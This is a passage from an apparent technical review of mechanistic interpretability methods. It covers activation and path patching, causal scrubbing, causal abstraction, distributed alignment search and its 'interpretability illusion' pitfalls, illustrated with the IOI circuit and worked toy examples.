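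The researchers also checked the heads' output weights separately. They took the vector for a name after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called these heads name movers.

The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The match between a head's query and the keys of earlier tokens determines where the head attends, and the head then copies values from those tokens. Wang and colleagues patched connections into the name movers' queries and found four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, which are called the S-inhibition heads. These heads mostly attend to the second "John". Patching all four connections together moved the name movers' attention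 towards the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the place where it first occurred. The researchers tested this using ordinary activation patching with sentences designed to distinguish the two possibilities. For example, swapping the names in the opening clause moves the first "John" but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The table shows the logit difference after patching the heads' outputs.

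| Signal about the name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple formula fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position variable is 1 or −1, and the name variable is 1, 0 or −1. The network suppresses a name based more on its position than on which name it is. A map made with one contrast would have shown that these heads matter, but it couldn't have separated the position signal from the name signal.

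Wang and colleagues patched connections into the S-inhibition heads' values to find where the position signal comes from. Four heads had notable effects at the second "John". Two of them, which the researchers called duplicate-token heads, attend back to the first "John". The other two attend to the word after it, "went", as induction heads do. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came next. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already recorded at "went" that the word before was "John". The researchers found two previous-token heads, L4H11 and L2H2, by path patching into the induction heads' keys.

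The researchers then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences with an altered position signal. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

| Step | Evidence from patching | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | which heads feed the S-inhibition heads, and that they carry position | attention to the first "John" or the next word; behaviour on random tokens |
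| Suppress it | which heads change the name movers' queries, and the two signals | attention to the second "John" |
| Copy the other name | which heads write directly to the answer | attention to "Mary"; output weights that copy names |

The evidence is weakest for the detection step. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the duplicate-token heads' weights really compare tokens, and they couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also studied only attention heads. The network couldn't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed, but none of the three steps involves those layers.

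The researchers did test one prediction, that repeating both names should confuse the network if it relies on repetition. To repeat "Mary" as well as "John", they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The network preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the role of repetition, but the three steps, taken literally, would discard both names and leave no answer. The network still preferred "Mary" in about 77% of the sentences that repeated both names, so it must be using something the steps leave out.

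### Testing a whole set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the technique into a test of a complete explanation. The researcher lists every path from input to output that is supposed to matter. Those paths receive the original input, while the others receive a different one. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

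Suppose a network has two layers that each add their result to the residual stream. Layer 1 doubles the input, and layer 2 squares whatever is in the stream. The original input is 1 and the replacement is 0.

| Paths that receive 0 | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| layer 1 to layer 2 | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| layer 1 straight to the output | (2 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 10 |
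| both | (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 2 |

An ordinary patch of layer 1 lowers the output by 10, as the last row shows. The path patches show that 8 of that drop comes through layer 2. If layer 2 ignored layer 1, the output in the second row would be 12. It is 4, so that explanation is wrong.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. In the standard account, an induction head's keys depend on a previous-token head, while its queries and values come directly from the tokens. The researchers measured how much the network's loss (its prediction error) on web text changed when they tested each version of this account. A score of 100% means the loss didn't change on any example, and 0% means the account does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter.

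| Restricted input to the induction heads | Standard account | After revising the paths |
|---|---|---|
| values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| all three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The revision let the induction heads also read what first-layer heads had written about the current token. This helped with values and queries but barely with keys, which suggests that the keys also use information from earlier in the text. A low score shows that some path outside the list matters, but even a high score would only show where the information travels, not what operations the network performs on it.

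### Causal scrubbing keeps only the proposed variables

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests claims about what the sites represent as well as how they are connected. Suppose a network reads three numbers and checks whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that site A records whether the first number is greater than 3, site B does the same for the second, and site D combines the two results. Under this hypothesis, the third number and site C don't matter.

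If the input is (5, 6, 7), the experimenter can replace A's state with its state on (8, 0, 4), because 8, like 5, is greater than 3. B's state can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's state can come from any input. The procedure applies such replacements recursively, from the output back to the input. At A, for instance, it also draws the second and third numbers at random, because A is supposed to depend only on the first. It holds fixed only the values of the proposed variables.

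If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses. This may be a connection, such as one from C to D, or detail within a site. For example, A may record how far the number is above 3. Comparing more and less specific hypotheses can help locate the error.

Redwood Research tested hypotheses this way on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its basic hypothesis was that some heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and another head checks the nesting. Adding a detailed account of how the network counts preserved 88% of its performance. Adding an account of the nesting check instead preserved 84%, and adding both preserved 72%. For induction heads, a simple hypothesis preserved 35%, and a revised one, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens among other changes, preserved 86%. The induction scores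 aren't comparable with the path-patching scores, because Redwood Research used only text where induction was likely to help.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. An incomplete hypothesis can also pass the test. If the hypothesis omits attention heads that make the right answer less likely, scrubbing those heads may improve performance and hide drops caused by scrubbing other parts of the model.

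Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later commented that the team abandoned interpretability work within months because of the method's negative results. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of any model except toy ones. Another commenter replied that explanations of small modular-addition networks had held up well under the same test.

### Writing the algorithm as a causal model

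Every replacement in causal scrubbing preserves the value of the proposed variable. A stronger test, the interchange intervention, changes that value and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* sets out the theory behind it. The researcher writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model, which is a few variables with a rule for computing each one, and matches every variable to a site in the network. The researcher then replaces a variable's value in the causal model, makes the same replacement at the matching site in the network, and compares the two outputs.

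Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher proposes this model:

S = x1 + x2

answer = S + x3

Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. In the proposed algorithm, S is the sum of the first two numbers, so it is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the base value of S with the source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the state of the site thought to hold S from the source run into the base run. If the network answers 12, the result supports the proposal. If the site instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the network would answer 1 + 12 = 13.

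Other possibilities also make predictions:

| What the site holds | Patched answer, source 4, 5, 7 | Patched answer, source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x1 | 9 | 9 |
| x2 | 9 | 10 |
| x3 | 10 | 12 |
| x1 + x2 | 12 | 13 |
| x2 + x3 | 13 | 16 |
| x1 + x3 | 13 | 15 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 16 | 19 |

With the first source, an answer of 13 could come from either the last two numbers or the first and third. Every row gives a different answer with the second source.

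An ordinary causal-effect map would include the same experiment, with an answer of 12 recorded as a normalised score of (12 − 6) / (16 − 6) = 0.6. From that score alone, researchers would have no reason to suspect a sum of two numbers. With the proposed model, they can use the result as a test, because they know in advance which answer to expect for each pair of inputs.

Researchers summarise many such tests with interchange intervention accuracy:

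accuracy = patches whose output matches the model's prediction / all patches

If 930 of 1,000 patches give the predicted answer, the accuracy is 0.93. When the base and source are the same input, this is ordinary accuracy on the task. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, from the Stanford AI Lab, points out that a network can be perfect on the task and still score lower on this measure. A network that starts by adding x2 and x3 gives correct sums, but it would fail the test for S at any site that holds x2 + x3. The score also depends on the choice of pairs, because the test is easy to pass when the patch shouldn't change the answer.

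### Finding a variable spread over several neurons

So far the variable S has had a site to itself. In practice, a network may spread one variable over many neurons that also hold other things. Suppose two neurons store S and x3 as follows, and later layers use them to compute S + x3:

neuron 1 = 0.6 × S − 0.8 × x3

neuron 2 = 0.8 × S + 0.6 × x3

For the same base and source (1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 7), patching gives these results:

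| Copied from the source | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| neuron 1 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 5.92 |
| neuron 2 | −0.6 | 11.4 | 16.08 |
| both neurons | −0.2 | 11.4 | 16 |
| only the part along (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12 |

A neuron-by-neuron map would suggest that neuron 2 does nearly everything and neuron 1 nearly nothing. No combination of whole neurons gives 12, although S is there. To move S alone, the experimenter has to change the state only along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8):

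patched state = base state + [u · (source state − base state)] u

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this direction, or several directions if the variable needs more than one. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the state, swaps the chosen coordinates between base and source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights don't change. Grant and colleagues describe DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with the remaining directions left for information that isn't part of the algorithm.

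The original DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns that number, by training a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments on two tasks. In the first, a network judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, and the aligned variable represented whether the objects in a pair were equal. In the second, the variable was the relation between two words, as in the entailment algorithm that Geiger, Richardson and Potts had tested earlier. The researchers then checked whether each aligned subspace could be broken down into parts that represented the individual inputs. The equality subspace could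 not, but the relation subspace could be split into parts that identified the two words. The second network may therefore have been storing the words' identities rather than a computed relation. Because DAS searches for directions that produce a good alignment, a successful result needs further checks of this kind.

### Rebuilding a patch from words and roles

A description of how a network stores information can also predict the outcome of a patch. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that a state is a sum of terms, each binding a word to its role. In their account, the state for "the linguist will see the student" contains terms for "linguist" as subject, "see" as verb and "student" as object. Each term is the product of a vector for the word and a vector for the role, so a word has the same vector in every role.

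Zhang and McCoy tested this on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should end in "linguist". A second prompt had "actor" as the subject instead. In a standard experiment, the replacement state comes from running the model on the second prompt. They instead calculated it from the first prompt's state by replacing the term for "linguist" with the term for "actor". They trained a separate set of word and role vectors for each layer and repeated the patch at every layer and token position.

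| Model | Correlation with standard patching scores | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The match is striking, but the experiment tests only part of the proposal. Each pair of prompts differed only in the subject, so the role never changed. A table with a separate, unrelated vector for every word in the subject role could have predicted the same patches. Zhang and McCoy have other evidence for shared word vectors, including good approximations of word–role pairs they had left out of training, but all the sentences had the same subject–verb–object form. The result also doesn't show how the models turn an active sentence into a passive one, only how they store the subject.

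### When probes and patches disagree

Arithmetic lets researchers write down the candidate algorithm exactly. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D is the digit's position, counting from 0 at the right, and the formula is

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod" means the remainder after division. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 6, which is also the answer. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they hadn't seen in training.

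A network that followed the formula step by step would compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat first looked for these quantities with linear probes, which are simple functions fitted to predict a quantity from a network's states. At the token for D, the probes explained essentially all the variation in Bᴰ and 96% of the variation in the quotient N / Bᴰ. From these results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the network follows the formula.

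They then patched the route by which the answer positions read from the token for D, replacing only what those positions received and leaving the token's own states unchanged. Each replacement came from a prompt that differed in just one of N, B and D. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the table shows what should happen if the route carries the rounded quotient, and what the measured pattern implies instead.

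| Replacement prompt | Answer if the route carries the quotient | Answer implied by the measured pattern |
|---|---|---|
| N = 200 | 12 | 6 (original answer kept in 100% of cases) |
| B = 10 | 10 | 6 (original answer kept in 100% of cases) |
| D = 0 | 4 | 4 (answer switched in 99.84% of cases) |

The route therefore carries information to the answer positions about which digit to find, but it doesn't carry a quotient. A search for the networks' most important connections found mainly separate routes for N, B and D, which meet at the answer positions. Keeping only those connections preserved 93.4% accuracy.

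The probes correctly detected the quantities in the network's states. But the quantities were also substantially present in untrained networks, so finding them was weak evidence that training had produced the steps. The patching results refute the proposal that the network computes the quotient at the token for D and passes it on. They don't rule out the formula altogether, because Darade and Thorat didn't work out what happens at the answer positions, where the network could still be dividing and taking remainders.

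Similar conflicts occur in networks that weren't trained on arithmetic problems. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that generate equations to fit data, and found that neither probes nor direct logit attribution reliably identified the components the network used. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output adds to the answer's logit, much like the output-weight check in the IOI study. Such evidence is more convincing when interventions have already shown that the component matters, as they had in the IOI study.

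### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can't check a proposed algorithm for GPT-2 against a known correct one, but they can build networks that run a known algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network that determines whether two pairs of shapes are both equal or both unequal. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair. With three shapes and four places, there are 81 possible inputs. Each variable can therefore be tested on 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and there are 531,441 combinations when both variables take their values from separate source inputs. The network and the algorithm give the same output for all of them.

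This is a useful positive control because any accuracy below 100% with the correct sites means something is wrong with the method or its code. An ordinary network trained on the same task, as in the original DAS study, is a harder case. Inspecting its weights reveals nothing obvious, but DAS finds a rotation under which the same algorithm fits.

The Tracr compiler can produce test networks from many programs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses one that ranks each of three tokens by counting how many of the others are smaller, so that 5, 2, 9 becomes 1, 0, 2. The researchers know exactly how the network's states encode the tokens and ranks, so encoding errors can't explain a bad score. A good metric also has to reject wrong descriptions, so for a simulated magnet the study includes a model with twice the true coupling strength and another case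 with added noise.

The other approach is to train a network to match a chosen algorithm. Stanford AI Lab calls this interchange intervention training. In the addition example, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights until it answers 6 for the input 1, 2, 3, and answers 12 for the same input when the chosen site receives its state from 4, 5, 7. DAS instead keeps the weights fixed and looks for the variable.

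Whether a network is compiled from a known algorithm or trained to match one, researchers can count how many of the true sites a method finds, how many false ones it adds, and whether it gives a wrong algorithm a low score. A good result doesn't guarantee equal success on a language model. In most compiled networks, effects add up, which makes these networks easy cases for single-site patching. Networks trained to match an algorithm can be messier, but the training controls only the chosen sites. Unless researchers also check the rest of the network, they may miss a second route to the answer that isn't part of the known algorithm.

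## Does passing the test show that the network runs that algorithm?

An algorithm passes an interchange test when patching the matched site changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. A pass is stronger evidence when a wrong algorithm would be less likely to pass. If the site is a single attention head, researchers can do little to tune the result. DAS, however, searches all the directions in a state for one that gives the predicted answers, and it may find one that the network never uses.

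### A direction that works where the whole state has no effect

Suppose a site holds two numbers, u and w, and the network outputs w. The state (u, w) is (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input.

| Copied from the source | Patched state | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| only the part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| only the part along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

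The two inputs differ only in u, which doesn't affect the output, so copying the whole state has no effect on it either. Patching along (1, 1) takes u + w from the source, where it is 1, and keeps u − w from the base, where it is −1. This gives the state (0, 1), so the patch raises w to 1, although w is 0 on both inputs. If an algorithm predicted a rise of 1, DAS could find this direction and get a perfect match.

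Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a disconnected part (here u), which changes with the input but can't affect the output, and a dormant part (here w), which can affect the output but doesn't change with the input. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect downstream, which gives DAS many disconnected directions to choose from.

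They found a case in the IOI task. DAS identified a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. According to figures that Tanyel and Ayvaz quote from the study, patching along the direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

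The table could also mean that (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry the variable and normally cancel each other out, and that the patch separates them. This reading is mathematically equivalent, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible for real networks, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a perfectly balanced pair.

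In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others objected to the word "illusion". They would treat such cases, where researchers could substantiate them, as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" (quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz). According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they also argued that an explanation found with DAS is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model. Both points are compatible with the example. Someone can raise the output along (1, 1), but it would be false to say that the network normally passes the variable along that direction, because neither input changes w.

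The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant part, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz later gave a more general account. Let Δ be the change in the state from base to source, and g the gradient of the metric with respect to the state. If we ignore curvature, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

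effect of d = (g · d)(d · Δ)

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives g · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign. In the example, the effects are +1 and −1, which add up to 0.

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between g and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, and all pairs of prompts share the same g, then

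largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when g and Δ point the same way, 1.5 when they are 60° apart and about 3.4 at 80°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the final state, just before the network computes its logits, on tasks that always contrast the same two answers. The median was 79.7°. At that angle, a single direction can have more than three times the effect of the whole state.

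Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the effect of switching the whole input. Training therefore keeps moving towards the direction with the largest effect. A squared error with the total effect as its target penalises overshooting. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with both objectives, starting from the same directions, on tasks from six published sources in 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

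At the final state, patching everything gives exactly the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect across models. With squared error, DAS was typically within 3% of the total effect. Only the objective had changed, so it must account for most of the excess.

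The whole-state effect inside the network isn't known in advance, so the researchers measured it at 18,221 sites in six small models, where each site is a combination of layer and sentence region. The effect of DAS with cross-entropy was significantly larger at 16,489 of these sites, by a median of 0.14 times the total effect. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect where whole-state patching had no significant one. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04.

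Training a direction to match the total effect doesn't help much at these sites, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. Directions trained this way with squared error exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09, nearly as much as those trained with cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the site's own whole-state effect as the target, the excess mostly disappeared. Untrained directions can also produce an excess. Summed over sites, the average difference between two classes of states and the average gradient each gave slightly less than the whole-state effect, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times as much.

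Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. Patching a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched site, even where copying the whole state would leave their attention unchanged. Holding the later attention weights at their values from the base run removed 58% of the summed excess, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

The first-order theory is less reliable here than at the final state. It only partly predicted which sites would show the most excess, and at 4,894 sites at least one trained direction exceeded the theoretical maximum. But the comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects were measured by running the patches.

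### Checking a learned direction against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. To make the comparison stricter, they patch the site both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever gives the site the larger effect. If the learned effect is even larger, they attribute the difference to the training objective. If only the learned effect is above zero, it shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses the site. They also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed.

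The table shows the results of the check on the earlier film review ("I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it") in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each effect is given as a share of the total effect.

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
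| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching shows that "sweet" at layer 8 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10, although the learned effects alone would suggest the reverse. This check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts and no gradients, so it adds little to the compute needed to train DAS.

But the check measures only the size of an effect, and the effect of patching an illusory direction isn't always too large. Makelov and colleagues constructed a small network that stores its input x in the first and third of three numbers, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Raising x by 1 raises the third number by 1, which raises the output by 1. Patching the same change along (1, 1, 0) raises the first and second numbers by ½ each, which also raises the output by 1. The ratio is therefore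 1, even though the patch changes the output through the second number, which doesn't carry x when the network runs normally.

Patching a direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state and still be informative. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for the positions of the names in IOI and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. A whole-state effect of zero also doesn't prove that the network ignores a site. If the site matters only in combination with several others, as in an "and" network, patching it together with just one of them can still miss its contribution.

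Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that give the predicted answer, can hide a patching effect larger than the total effect because it ignores how far the output moves. Accuracy can also be inflated. Copying the whole final state reproduces the network's own answer to the source input, including any mistakes. In 555 of the 1,103 cases in which DAS exceeded the total effect, patching its learned direction had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching, and so matched the algorithm better than the network itself did.

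Published rankings have the same problem. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores methods by the size of their effects. At every model size tested, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that essentially all of this lead was excess, so the lead doesn't show that DAS locates variables better than other methods.

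### Two algorithms that pass in the same network

Even without learned directions, more than one explanation can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes whether exactly one input is 1, the same task as in the earlier two-network example.

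The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and keeping the circuits that still gave every right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activations. In a separate search, they started from two algorithms for the task and tried to match each algorithm's variables to every possible group of neurons.

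| Question | What counts as passing | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the task? | the part gives every right answer alone | 85 circuits |
| What does a circuit compute? | every neuron's activations fit a logic gate | about 536 interpretations per circuit |
| Which algorithm does the network run? | perfect interchange intervention accuracy | both algorithms tried |
| Where does it run? | perfect interchange intervention accuracy | 159 matches in total |

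Uniqueness failed at every stage, but some of the four results are more worrying than others. The circuits and their interpretations, which account for 45,543 of the explanations, passed weaker tests. A circuit only had to give the right answers, and an interpretation only had to fit the activations, without patching to check whether changing a gate's value had the expected effect. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed the stricter interchange test.

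Some of those 159 may also be compatible with each other. The study counts the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network that copies a value from one layer to the next holds it in both. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms passed the test. A network with spare neurons might contain the intermediate steps of both, in which case perfect accuracy for one wouldn't rule out the other.

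As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons.

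These are toy networks, and a language model trained on a huge range of text may have less spare capacity for any one task. The only larger network the researchers studied distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. This extends the first row of the table to more realistic data, but they didn't repeat the interchange test on this network.

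### Matching any algorithm to any network

The matches in that study swapped whole neurons. DAS allows more freedom, because it can rotate the state before swapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may rewrite the state in any way at all, as long as they can reverse the rewriting afterwards. They proved that every algorithm that solves the task then passes the interchange test perfectly in every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

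- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as they do for text.
- Different inputs give different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The earlier addition example, in which the proposed algorithm first computes S = x1 + x2, roughly illustrates why this works. Because every input has its own state, a researcher could write a lookup table that identifies the input from the state, calculates S, and stores it in a coordinate labelled "S". For the inputs 1, 2, 3, that coordinate contains 3. The researcher replaces it with 9 from the source input, and the table converts the result back into a state from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that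 such a state exists. The algorithm passes the test because the table calculates S, even though the network itself might never compute x1 + x2.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mild. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

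The proof doesn't establish whether researchers could find such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and trained it on the same objective. They began with the original DAS study's equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, two of the algorithms they tried fitted the first layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network computed the algorithms' variables. With the more flexible maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. Accuracy exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

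The next test used an algorithm for IOI whose one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the flexible maps gave near-perfect accuracy even with random weights, before any training. The two smallest models never learn the task. Near-perfect accuracy in these cases can't show that the network runs the algorithm, because the network can't do the task.

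The maps failed in some cases. Every map reached only about 50% accuracy on a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small for it. On IOI, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

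### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most obvious reply is to go back to rotations, which can't act as lookup tables, so the proof no longer applies. On IOI, accuracy with linear maps also followed the network's learning much more closely. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, while an eight-layer flexible map was near perfect throughout training.

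The restriction to linear maps needs a justification, though. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, linear maps will miss it, and a poor score will wrongly count against a correct algorithm. Researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable this way. This gives some support for using linear maps on language models, but most of the searches assumed linearity.

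Using linear maps also doesn't fix the earlier problems. A single direction is enough to produce an inflated effect. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task. The two competing algorithms in the small network both passed the test with maps that could only select whole neurons, which is an even tighter restriction.

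### Requiring the match to predict something new

Geiger and colleagues reply to the proof by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map can match to it, because the map lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every such match explains what the network does.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. It calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and separately records whether the first pair is equal, but never uses that record. The answer and the record together determine whether the second pair is equal, so a suitable map makes the circuit look as if it compares each pair and then compares the results. But to imitate a change to the first comparison, the experimenter has to replace the rule that calculates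 the answer. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm, but they understand why someone would refuse to call that algorithm the circuit's real method.

Geiger and colleagues propose judging explanations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both pairs differ. If the child really uses the two-step algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should be able to do the same task with arrows. A correspondence between the algorithm and the child's internal processing doesn't support that prediction if it holds only for the shapes and faces used to find it. Geiger and colleagues cite work on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions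 of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

The flexible maps for IOI failed this standard when the names changed. The standard therefore rules out at least some of the matches that the proof allows, without assuming that all variables are linear. But it doesn't specify how different the new inputs must be or how many successes are enough. Two algorithms can also make the same predictions on every new input that researchers try. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of systems and tasks, so their account gives a reason to prefer some maps but no general rule for choosing them.

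### Adding interventions that separate the candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example where better-chosen interventions restore a unique answer. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A proposed circuit keeps some components and fixes the others at 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
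|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary inputs in the first two columns can't distinguish the three circuits. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because the two one-component circuits are equally simple and both incomplete. Setting A and B separately leaves only the circuit that contains both. As long as at least one candidate is exactly right, adding interventions can shorten the list of candidates that fit but can't lengthen it.

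In the small network, someone who already knew about the two pathways could choose interventions to separate them. In a large network, a backup may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which patches would expose it. Two algorithms passed the test in the small network, even though swapping values between inputs is a richer test than checking whether a circuit gives the right answers. The score for one algorithm also gives no information about untested candidates.

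### Running the same analysis on random networks

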